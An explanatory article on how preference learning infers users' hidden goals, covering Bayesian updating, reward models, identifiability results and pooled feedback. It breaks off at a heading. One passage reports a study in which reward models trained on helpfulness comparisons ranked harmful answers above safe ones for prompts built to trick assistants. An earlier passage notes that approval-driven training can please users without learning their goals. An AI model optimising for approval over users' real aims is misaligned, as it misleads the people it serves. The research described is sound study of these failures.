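# Identifying a user's hidden goals when one response suits several preferences

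## What does it mean for one response to suit several goals?

People don't always tell an AI assistant why they want help. Goal inference is the task of working out a user's purpose from what they write, choose and approve. It is part of preference learning, the branch of machine learning in which engineers train a system on people's judgments of its responses instead of writing rules for what makes a good one. Goal inference is harder when one reply would satisfy users with different goals, because a user's approval of that reply is no evidence of which goal they have. Even an assistant with a long record of approval can go wrong when those goals later call for different replies. The assistant can use the conversation history, which is everything it and the user have said before the current reply, in this conversation or earlier ones, but whether this resolves the ambiguity depends on what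 the history contains.

### The contract clause

Suppose a user pastes in a clause from a contract and asks for an explanation. The user wants either to decide whether to sign (goal A) or to prepare to negotiate (goal B). A *goal* here is what the user is trying to achieve, and it determines how the user ranks possible responses. The assistant does not observe the goal and has no reason to favour either one, so it gives each a prior probability of one half.

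As an example with invented numbers, suppose the assistant can choose between two replies. One is a plain summary of the clause, which users approve with probability 0.9 whichever goal they have. The other goes through the risks and recommends whether to sign. Users with goal A approve this signing reply with probability 0.9, but users with goal B, who want to change the clause, approve it with probability 0.3.

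Bayes' rule converts a reaction into new probabilities for the goals. Multiply each goal's prior probability by the probability of the reaction under that goal, then divide by the total over both goals. The result is the *posterior*, the probabilities of the possible goals once the evidence is in. For approval of the summary:

P(A | approval) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

The assistant is back where it started. Disapproval would not have helped either, since it has probability 0.1 under both goals. The signing reply is another matter:

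P(A | approval) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

P(A | disapproval) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

The summary is a *shared response*, one that is equally likely to win approval under each goal. The signing reply is a *separating response*, one whose chance of approval differs between the goals, so the user's reaction is evidence of which goal they have. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between the reaction's probabilities under the two goals, not on their size. Approval of the signing reply is three times as likely under A as under B, whereas disapproval is seven times as likely under B as under A, so a complaint is stronger evidence than a thank-you.

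To get this information, the assistant has to accept a lower chance of approval. If the two goals are equally likely, the probability of approval is 0.9 for the summary and 0.6 for the signing reply (the average of 0.9 and 0.3). Training that rewards approval one turn at a time will favour the summary, and an assistant trained that way can please its users indefinitely without learning anything about their goals.

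This calculation assumes that users with goal B approve with probability 0.3. They may approve more often, out of politeness or because they take the reply as a hint that they should be thinking about signing. If they approve with probability 0.8, approval should raise the probability of A only to 0.53, but an assistant still using 0.3 will raise it to 0.75. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013) describes something close to this in a Microsoft study of people using Excel. Experts in a separate room watched the users' screens and typed advice, without knowing what tasks the users were working on. Even when the advice was wrong, users often began trying the features it mentioned. The experts took this behaviour, which their own advice had prompted, as confirmation that they had guessed the goal, and kept giving advice for the wrong one.

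### From preferences to rewards

Much of an assistant's training usually relies on comparisons between responses, in addition to approval of single responses. A *preference* is a particular user's ranking of one response over another in a particular situation. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each response a number for how well it serves the user's goal, so goals A and B have different reward functions. The summary earns a higher reward than the signing reply under B, but the two earn equal rewards under A if approval depends only on reward.

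The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response i to response j depends on the difference between their rewards, r(i) and r(j):

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

If i's reward is higher by 1, people should prefer it in about 73% of comparisons. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so on this model a user with goal A who had to choose between the two contract replies would be equally likely to pick either.

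In practice nobody has the reward function, so engineers estimate it. Lambert (2025) describes the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Engineers then take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single score. The result is the *reward model*, which is trained on people's comparisons to estimate the reward function. For each comparison, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty across all comparisons. The assistant is then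 trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response, so it can take into account information about the user's goal only if one of them contains it.

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as Lambert notes. Two such reward functions are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they predict exactly the same data, so more data can't distinguish them. This is harmless here because both functions rank every response identically. But formal results on reward learning prove that choices can leave much more than a constant undetermined, and then the equivalent reward functions may describe users who want quite different things.

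### Scarce, noisy and uninformative data

An assistant that cannot tell A from B may have too little data. After the user approves the signing reply once, the assistant still has a one in four chance of being wrong, and further reactions to replies of that kind would lower that risk.

The data may instead be noisy, because people misread replies, judge in a hurry and contradict themselves. Suppose users approve the signing reply with probability 0.65 under A and 0.55 under B. One approval then raises the probability of A from 0.5 to only 0.54. More data still solves the problem, but the assistant needs much more of it.

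A separate problem arises when the data could never distinguish the goals. If the assistant only ever gives the summary, a thousand approvals multiply the probability of each goal by the same factor, and the posterior stays at 0.5. This would be true even if there were no noise and every user approved the summary every time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the more general point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when two reward functions lead to exactly the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them.

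In statistics, something is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would in principle be enough to recover it. The user's goal is not identifiable from reactions to the summary, but it is identifiable from reactions to signing replies, provided that the goal stays the same and the assistant has the approval probabilities right. In the long run, the user will approve either nine in ten of those replies or three in ten, depending on the goal.

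These problems are easy to confuse because each leaves a model unsure about the user. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups data quality, disagreement between annotators and ambiguity of preferences under one heading. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether ten times as much of the same data would help. If it wouldn't, the assistant needs a different kind of data rather than more approvals of summaries.

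### When the ambiguity matters

An assistant does not always need to find out the user's goal. If both users need a plain summary, an assistant that gives one loses nothing by not knowing which of them it is talking to. Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition for this. Data are sufficient for an application if all reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in that application, even if the data leave the reward function itself ambiguous. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which restates the framework, explains that it mainly models the limit of infinite data. The framework therefore isolates the ambiguity that more data would not remove.

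In the contract example, the data are reactions to summaries, which are the same under A and B. The application is first to explain the clause, and the summary does that equally well for both users, so the condition holds. Then the user asks for a draft answer to the other side. Under A the right draft accepts or declines the contract, and under B it proposes new wording. If A and B are equally likely, and users approve the draft that fits their goal with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, the assistant can expect approval with probability 0.6 whichever draft it writes. Knowing the goal would raise this to 0.9. The ambiguity made no difference one turn earlier but now lowers the probability of approval by 0.3, although the assistant's information about the user has not changed (unless the wording of the new request reveals the goal).

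Three decades earlier, van Beek and Cohen (1991) made the same distinction for question-answering systems in *Resolving plan ambiguity for cooperative response generation*. In one example, a cook making marinara sauce asks an expert whether red wine is a good choice. The dish could be fettuccine, spaghetti or chicken. Red wine goes with all of them, so the expert can say yes without knowing which it is. But if the expert also knows that the dinner guest is a vegetarian, the expert should check that the cook is not making a meat dish. Van Beek and Cohen proposed that a system answer directly if all the plans the user might have are sound, or if all have the same fault. Otherwise, it should ask questions only until the remaining ambiguity makes no difference to the answer. The system could leave that ambiguity for later queries to resolve. This is sensible only if the clarifying query arrives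 before one on which a wrong guess would have serious consequences, which is not guaranteed.

An assistant can sometimes construct a shared response on purpose by covering every reading of a request. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AMBIGQA*, studied questions that people had typed into Google and found that over half had more than one plausible answer. For example, a system asked when the first Harry Potter film came out could give 4 November 2001, for the London premiere, or 16 November, for the cinema release. Their task requires all the plausible answers, each paired with a version of the question reworded to fit it. Such a reply serves everyone who asked, so a user's thanks would not reveal which date they wanted. The method works less well for letters than for dates, because a draft that both accepts the contract and reopens it helps neither user.

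Misunderstanding a user's goals matters more when the assistant acts on the user's behalf. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) discuss AI agents that can shop, book flights and run code. They argue that user and agent need to establish common ground about the user's goals so that they can correct misunderstandings before the agent does something irreversible. For example, a user preparing for a negotiation can ask for another draft if they dislike the first, but an agent that has already sent the other side an acceptance may have ended the negotiation.

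### Origins in plan recognition and user modelling

Work on inferring what users want from dialogue is much older than today's language models. In the 1990s it belonged to plan recognition, the inference of a person's plan from actions or utterances, and to user modelling, in which a program keeps a description of its user's knowledge, goals and tastes. Sandra Carberry, writing in *CLiFF Notes*, a laboratory report edited by Stone and Levison (1995), described consultations in which an expert, who knows more about the domain, and a client, who knows his own circumstances and intentions, build a plan together. With Stephanie Elzer and Jennifer Chu-Carroll, she developed a way of recognising a client's tastes during the dialogue. As Zukerman and Litman recount in *Natural Language Processing and User Modeling*, a course adviser of this kind could learn that a student likes afternoon courses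 from a plain statement, or deduce it from the suggestions the student had rejected. Jameson, Schäfer and colleagues (1995), in *Adaptive Provision of Evaluation-Oriented Information*, similarly used Bayes' rule in PRACMA, a program that plays a used-car seller. When the program mentions a car's mileage and the customer answers "That's good", it raises its estimate of how much mileage and reliability matter to that customer. They also recognised that a reaction to high horsepower is especially informative, because horsepower counts in favour of sportiness and against environmental friendliness, so the reaction helps separate the two preferences. Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, inferred the goals of Excel users from their actions and the words of their queries, and a derivative of it shipped in January 1997 as the Office Assistant. Most of the early dialogue systems were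 never released to the public. By Zukerman and Litman's account, they typically worked on only a few hand-crafted examples, and nobody seriously evaluated whether adapting to the user helped.

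## What can a person's choices reveal about their goals?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a person's goals, represented as a reward function, from their choices. Economists do something similar when they infer what consumers want from what they buy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Even a complete record of one person's choices usually fits many reward functions. How many it fits depends on the variety of situations in the record and on what the observer assumes about how people turn goals into choices.

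### One choice, several reward functions

Suppose the assistant offers the user with the contract clause three replies: the summary, the signing reply and a plan for negotiating. The user picks the summary every time. Under goal A (deciding whether to sign), the rewards might be 2 for the summary, 2 for the signing reply and 0 for the plan. Under goal B (preparing to negotiate), they might be 2 for the summary, 0 for the signing reply and 2 for the plan. A choice is *optimal* if no available alternative has a higher reward, so the summary is optimal under both goals. It is also optimal for a user who gives all three replies the same reward.

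If the assistant stops offering the summary, a user with goal A will take the signing reply and a user with goal B will take the plan. A record of the user's past choices, however long, does not predict which of the two they will take.

Most research in this field studies sequences of choices, in which each choice affects what happens next. A person may therefore choose something for its own sake or for what it leads to, and the choice alone doesn't show which. The *environment* consists of the situations a person can be in, the actions they can take, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. Models of these choices multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step the person has to wait for it.

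### What each kind of data leaves open

As explained in the previous section, ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues derive this condition by grouping reward functions that would produce the same data.

One kind of data is more informative than another if it splits the other's classes of indistinguishable goals into smaller ones. If each kind splits some classes that the other leaves whole, an observer has less ambiguity with both than with either alone.

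Skalse and colleagues describe classes of reward functions that the data can't tell apart by listing the changes to a reward function that would leave the data exactly the same. Their results cover optimal choices, noisy choices and comparisons. A noisy chooser usually takes the better action, and does so more often as the difference in reward grows, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

| What the observer sees | Changes to the reward function that leave the data the same |
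|---|---|
| Optimal choices | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every situation |
| Noisy choices | Moving reward between steps; moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole sequences of events | Moving reward between steps, by the same amount at every starting point; changing the reward of events that cannot happen |
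| Error-free comparisons of whole sequences | All the changes in the row above; multiplying every reward by the same positive number; possibly others |

*Potential shaping* moves reward between steps. It assigns a number Φ to each situation and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is positive just after the user reads the summary and zero everywhere else, the user gains γΦ on arriving there and loses Φ one step later. Discounting reduces the later loss to γΦ, so the gain and loss cancel. Someone who enjoys summaries but dislikes whatever follows can therefore make exactly the same choices as someone who has neither feeling.

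Users who want opposite outcomes can still make the same choices if each action has the same average reward for both. Suppose a letter to the other side has an even chance of being accepted. One user gets a reward of 2 from acceptance and 0 from refusal. Another wants an excuse to walk away, and gets 0 from acceptance and 2 from refusal. The letter is worth 1 on average to both, so they send it equally often. If the chance of acceptance rises to 90%, the letter is worth 1.8 to the first user and 0.2 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, the old data may place no limit on the action's expected reward there. Their proof requires reward functions that can depend on the outcome as well as the action, as they do in this example.

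When people make no mistakes, their comparisons can reveal the order of their preferences without revealing how strong those preferences are. Suppose a user ranks better terms above the current terms, and the current terms above no deal. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 3, 1 and 0. Negotiating has an even chance of winning better terms or losing the deal, so it is worth 1.5 under either set. Signing now is worth 2 under the first set, so the user should sign, but only 1 under the second, so the user should negotiate. A perfectly consistent ranking of the three results can't show which set is right.

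How often a user makes mistakes shows how much they care, which the order of their preferences alone does not show. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the user picks better terms over current terms in 73% of comparisons with the first set of rewards and 88% with the second. But this inference relies on the model being right about how people err, and Skalse and colleagues caution that other kinds of noise may carry no such information.

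### Watching one person in several environments

Some of this ambiguity comes only from the choice of scale for rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations behaves in every environment exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call this *representational* unidentifiability, and it is harmless. They also include in this category a person who is indifferent to everything. Such indifference is compatible with any behaviour, so no experiment can rule it out, and the observer has to assume that the person cares about something.

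*Experimental* unidentifiability arises when two goals lead a person to make the same choices in the observed environment but would lead to different choices in another. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest path to a square x and stays there. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may have a smaller reward, so that the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding too. In a further maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the distances are exactly 11 and 4 steps, this choice implies that y's reward is at least 0.9⁷, or 48%, of x's.

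An observer who can design the environments an agent acts in needs only a few to estimate its rewards closely. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the observer first has the agent choose between pairs of situations, many pairs at a time, to find the one it likes best and the one it likes least. The observer then has the agent choose between each remaining situation and a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 situations, this takes about 7 environments to find the best, 7 to find the worst and 7 more to estimate every other reward to within 1% of the range between the lowest and highest rewards. The number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of situations.

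Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rearrange a user's circumstances so freely, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls. In a grid of 100 squares, one had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried many methods that used a single maze, and even the best misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

Amin and Singh's agents never make mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider noisy choosers and show exactly what one environment leaves open. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, T(s′|s,a) for the probability that this leads to situation s′, and λ for the amount of noise in their choices. Then take any function v at all, and define the reward as

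r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next situations. This reward function produces exactly the observed choices, and v(s) is the long-run value that the person expects from situation s. The choices therefore place no restriction on the long-run values. A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. With n situations and k actions, the reward function has n × k numbers. Because the choice probabilities in each situation add up to one, the observer learns only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknown.

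A second environment can help show why a user prefers one reply. Suppose a user asks for the summary rather than the signing reply 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1 in total reward if λ is 1. The user may like the summary itself better by 1, or may like the two replies equally but prefer what the summary leads to. Now suppose the user makes the same choice in a setting where both replies lead to the same next step. If the rate is still 73%, the user likes the summary itself better, but if it falls to 50%, the user originally chose the summary for what came afterwards.

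Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can determine the whole reward function, up to a constant, if they are *value-distinguishing*. Mark the second environment's quantities with a prime. The condition is that

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w′(s) − γ′ Σ T′(s′|s,a) w′(s′)

can hold for every situation and action only if at least one of the functions w and w′ is constant. If other solutions exist, the observer can change the long-run values in both environments at once without disturbing either set of choices. The environments may differ in what actions lead to or in how heavily the person discounts the future.

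This condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as a count of independent equations. The unknowns are the long-run values of the n situations in each of the two environments, 2n in all, and one constant can never be determined. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if 2n − 1 of the equations for all situations and actions are independent. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random cases with 18 situations and 5 actions, and all of them had the required 35 independent equations.

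For an assistant, a new environment would be a different kind of request. A user who asks about ten contracts and does the same thing with each summary has in effect provided one environment ten times. The assistant would learn more from seeing the user handle a contract that is already signed, or one whose terms nobody can change. The user must have the same goal throughout, and the assistant must know what each reply is likely to lead to. The theorems also apply when the choices come from two different people, but only if those people share a reward function, and users whose feedback is combined may not.

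Sometimes a user's choices cannot fully reveal their goals, no matter how many environments we observe them in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with a variable that changes independently of the user's actions and of everything else, such as the time left before an offer expires. The user's choices cannot affect the time left, so they cannot show how much the user would value having more of it. This gap matters only when an assistant can ask for an extension.

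Even without identifying a person's reward function, an observer may be able to predict what the person would do in a new environment. According to Rolland and colleagues, data from two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if watching the person there would not narrow down the reward function any further. In one of their simulations, wind pushed an agent around a grid. The reward function was never identifiable, but after observing the agent in four environments with different winds, they could work out the best behaviour for any other wind. An assistant often needs only this kind of prediction, although it has to know enough about the new situation to check whether Rolland and colleagues' condition holds.

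### Goals and mistakes

These results assume that the observer knows how the person chooses, given a reward function, whether perfectly or with a particular kind of noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what the observer can still infer if they have to learn this as well. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion.

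Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function fits every behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. A user who always picks the signing reply may have goal A and choose well, or have goal B and choose badly. Observing a person in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

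Preferring simple explanations of a person's choices does not reliably reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and find that simplicity favours absurd explanations. One is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Another is that their only desire is to do exactly what they do. A third is that they hate doing exactly that and always choose what they hate most, although such a person sounds more complicated than an ordinary one. A program for any of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to generate anyway.

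A sensible explanation has to include more, because it must specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, and human biases are irregular. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments.

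Their result about opposites has a firmer basis. Reversing the sign of every reward in any explanation leaves the behaviour the same if the planner reverses the signs back before it acts. This makes the program only slightly longer in any reasonable programming language, so an assistant can't use a preference for simplicity to decide whether to pursue a reward function or its exact opposite.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's illustration, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was thinking about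 the cards or about Bob, and her behaviour on other occasions would also help. But interpreting that behaviour requires assumptions about what a sensible person would do.

### Adding assumptions about how people reason

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest that a small number of them, with enough data, might be sufficient to infer a person's goals.

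We can rule out the opposite goal if we assume only that people choose the response that serves their goal more than half the time. Suppose a user chooses the negotiating plan over the signing reply in 80% of comparisons. Under this assumption, the user has goal B and errs 20% of the time. Without it, the user could equally have goal A and err 80% of the time. The assumption seems reasonable for people who ask for help with a contract.

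Observing more choices doesn't help when the user's errors have a pattern. Suppose another user has goal B but tends to take whichever reply comes first, and the assistant always lists the signing reply first. The user picks it 8 times out of 10. The assistant doesn't know about this habit and assumes that people pick the signing reply with probability 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B. If it started with even odds, it now gives A a probability of more than 99%. A hundred choices in the same proportion would make it practically certain of the wrong goal. Shuffling the replies would expose the habit.

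Researchers have tried to supply better assumptions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes models that include people's impatience and attitudes to risk. It also reports that in 2021 Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested a range of models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn people's biases from data, in a separate step from learning the reward, but met serious practical difficulties.

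So the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann partly succeeds. Assumptions about human reasoning can make it possible to infer a person's goals from their choices, and better assumptions lead to better inferences. But choices alone cannot confirm that the assumptions are right, and people don't entirely agree on what good reasoning is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a decision problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A user's own words provide more evidence, but an assistant needs assumptions to interpret them too.

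### When a biased user looks unbiased

Even a simple and fully specified bias can be undetectable. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with its own unknown rate of success. After each choice the user sees whether it succeeded and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The user then draws a plausible success rate for each option from those beliefs and picks the highest. A biased user does all this correctly but misperceives the results. In the simplest version, the user sees a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that succeeds at rate μ then seems to succeed at rate

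ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

An unbiased user whose options actually succeeded at the rates ν would see the same mixture of results, form the same beliefs and make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can tell these two users apart by their choices alone, after any number of rounds. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, their classifiers were right half the time, no better than guessing.

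The two users may need different help. Suppose u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, and two ways of drafting a letter succeed 80% and 20% of the time. To the biased user they seem to succeed 40% and 70% of the time, so this user comes to favour the one that usually fails. An assistant that takes the user's choices at face value will keep drafting letters that way. The proof depends on the observer seeing only choices. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the real results could tell the users apart, so an assistant that finds out whether its drafts worked is better able to tell them apart too.

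Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, which they model as a tendency to see failures as successes. This tendency is stronger when the user is already more confident, and it can keep a user choosing a poor option permanently. It is an open question whether choices alone could reveal this bias, because the proof of indistinguishability covers only a bias that doesn't change with the user's beliefs.

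An intervention can reveal confirmation bias. The observer makes an option fail several times in a row, whatever its real success rate. An unbiased user loses confidence in the option and stops choosing it, while a user who is biased and already confident discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. In simulations, an observer could tell the two kinds of user apart about 95% of the time after 16 rounds of forced failures, if both kinds were equally common. A gentler version, which let users choose freely and made the option fail only when they picked it, took 27 rounds.

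The same test cannot always detect the fixed bias. If a user sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), a forced failure looks the same to them as to an unbiased user. Biechy and colleagues prove that no number of forced failures can then distinguish the two. If v is above zero, the two users respond differently, but the proof does not establish by how much.

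All the users in these experiments were simulated, and real ones would probably give up well before the sixteenth failure. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that nobody should fabricate results for real users. They recommend low-stakes tests, done with the user's consent, using counter-evidence the user can verify. The contract assistant could point out a real weakness in a draft the user favours and see whether they reconsider. If they don't, they may be biased or may know something about the other side that the assistant doesn't.

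## What is lost when feedback from many users is pooled?

Engineers usually train a reward model on comparisons from many people, without recording which answers came from the same person. Each person often gives only a few answers. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, give the example of Arena, a platform where people compare responses from two language models. Its January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

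Pooling feedback does no harm if all the users share a reward function. But they may belong to several *user types*, each with its own reward function, and then very different populations can produce the same pooled data.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model. In pooled data, this includes who made each comparison, what criterion they used and whether they were paying attention.

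In one paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families. Most of the feedback is then against showing it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose advice they need to work out how to afford college.

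An example with invented rewards shows why more feedback would not help. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the reward by 1 for the 80% of students with high incomes and raises it by 5 for the 20% with low incomes. The average change is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 5 = +0.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. Under the Bradley-Terry model, high-income students prefer the grant information in 27% of comparisons and low-income students in 99%, or 41% overall. A reward model fitted to that figure will score the grant information 0.35 below the other content. But the overall figure would also be 41% if mentioning the grant lowered every student's reward by 0.35, and in that case the chatbot should leave it out.

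Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited pooled comparisons, no method can recover the order of the average rewards for every population. Their proof covers people who choose without error. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends it to noisy choices, including those described by the Bradley-Terry model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model instead ranks responses by their *Borda counts*, named after a voting rule, when it has unlimited data and every pair of responses is compared equally often. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in an average of rewards. A low-income student who gains 5 from the grant information already chooses it 99% of the time, so one who gains 50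 can choose it at most one percentage point more often.

The two orders agree if people's rewards vary around the average in the same way for every response. The student aid example doesn't meet this condition because students differ far more about the grant than about other content.

A Borda count also depends on which alternatives people happened to see. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common user types give three responses these rewards:

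| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When the third response makes up 2% of the dataset, the second has the highest Borda count. At 4%, the first overtakes it, although nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues found the same effect when they estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda order in 306 of the questions, and the top option in 136.

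Borda counts can also favour a compromise that few people want. In another example, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward, 1 against 1.33 for the others, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of them, so a reward model will rank it first. Users who know this have a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants long summaries could rank the medium one below the short one to stop the medium one from winning.

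Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers used prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% for a model trained on both without labels showing which was which.

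Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models to give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. The ranges were wider, relative to the differences between responses, when the training data mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness. Judging each response by the bottom of its range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. The method is therefore a useful warning of disagreement, but it does not identify the cause. They count random error as hidden context too, so a wide range may come from two groups with opposite views or from one group that answers inconsistently.

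### Opposite users cancel out

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that pooled comparisons can lose all information about what people want. They describe each response by a list of features, such as relevance and style, and assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of them. If β is the user's list of weights, d is the difference in features between two responses, and σ(z) is the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring a response whose reward is higher by z, then the user prefers the first response with probability σ(β·d).

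Now suppose half the users have weights β and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, −β. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the share of all users who prefer the first response is

½ σ(β·d) + ½ σ(−β·d) = ½

Comparisons split evenly for every pair of responses and every β. The data are the same whether users feel strongly or not at all, and whether they disagree about relevance or about style. An engineer who saw these data might reasonably conclude that nobody had a preference.

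Few real populations consist entirely of users with exactly opposite preferences, but the same cancellation can happen among some of the users in a larger population. Two users with opposite preferences split evenly on every comparison, so replacing them with a different pair of opposites leaves the pooled data unchanged.

Asking people to pick the best of three responses can distinguish divided users from indifferent ones. Suppose a single feature measures how far a reply favours signing the contract, scoring +1 for the signing reply, 0 for the summary and −1 for the negotiating plan. Half the users give this feature a weight of 2 and half give it −2. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model makes the chance of picking a response proportional to the exponential of its reward. Users with weight 2 then pick the signing reply 87% of the time, the summary 12% and the plan 2%, and the others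 do the reverse. The pooled shares are 44%, 12% and 44%. With weights of 1 and −1 they would be 38%, 24% and 38%, and indifferent users would pick each reply a third of the time. The summary's share therefore falls as the users become more divided.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics that generalizes this. If infinitely many people each choose once among three responses, the whole distribution of weights is identifiable. The theorem requires a reward that is linear in known features, responses that vary enough in all of those features, and not too many users with extreme weights. It also requires that what people see does not depend on their weights. Engineers can arrange this by assigning prompts to paid annotators at random. But an assistant's own users write their own requests, and people with different goals are likely to ask for different things.

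Knowing how common each set of weights is among users also doesn't tell the assistant which set a particular user has. The distribution makes a good prior, but one choice from that user may leave several sets plausible. Chidambaram and colleagues show that recovering one person's weights from two-way comparisons requires at least as many suitably varied comparisons as there are weights. A realistic reward model has a great many weights, so the assistant would need a great many comparisons from each user.

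The weights can be hard to learn even when they are identifiable. In a simulation with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, each simulated user made one choice. Models trained on two-way choices predicted the preferences of the two opposite personalities with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Three-way choices raised both figures to 58.4%. Models trained on plenty of data with the true personality labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%.

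### Which preferences go together

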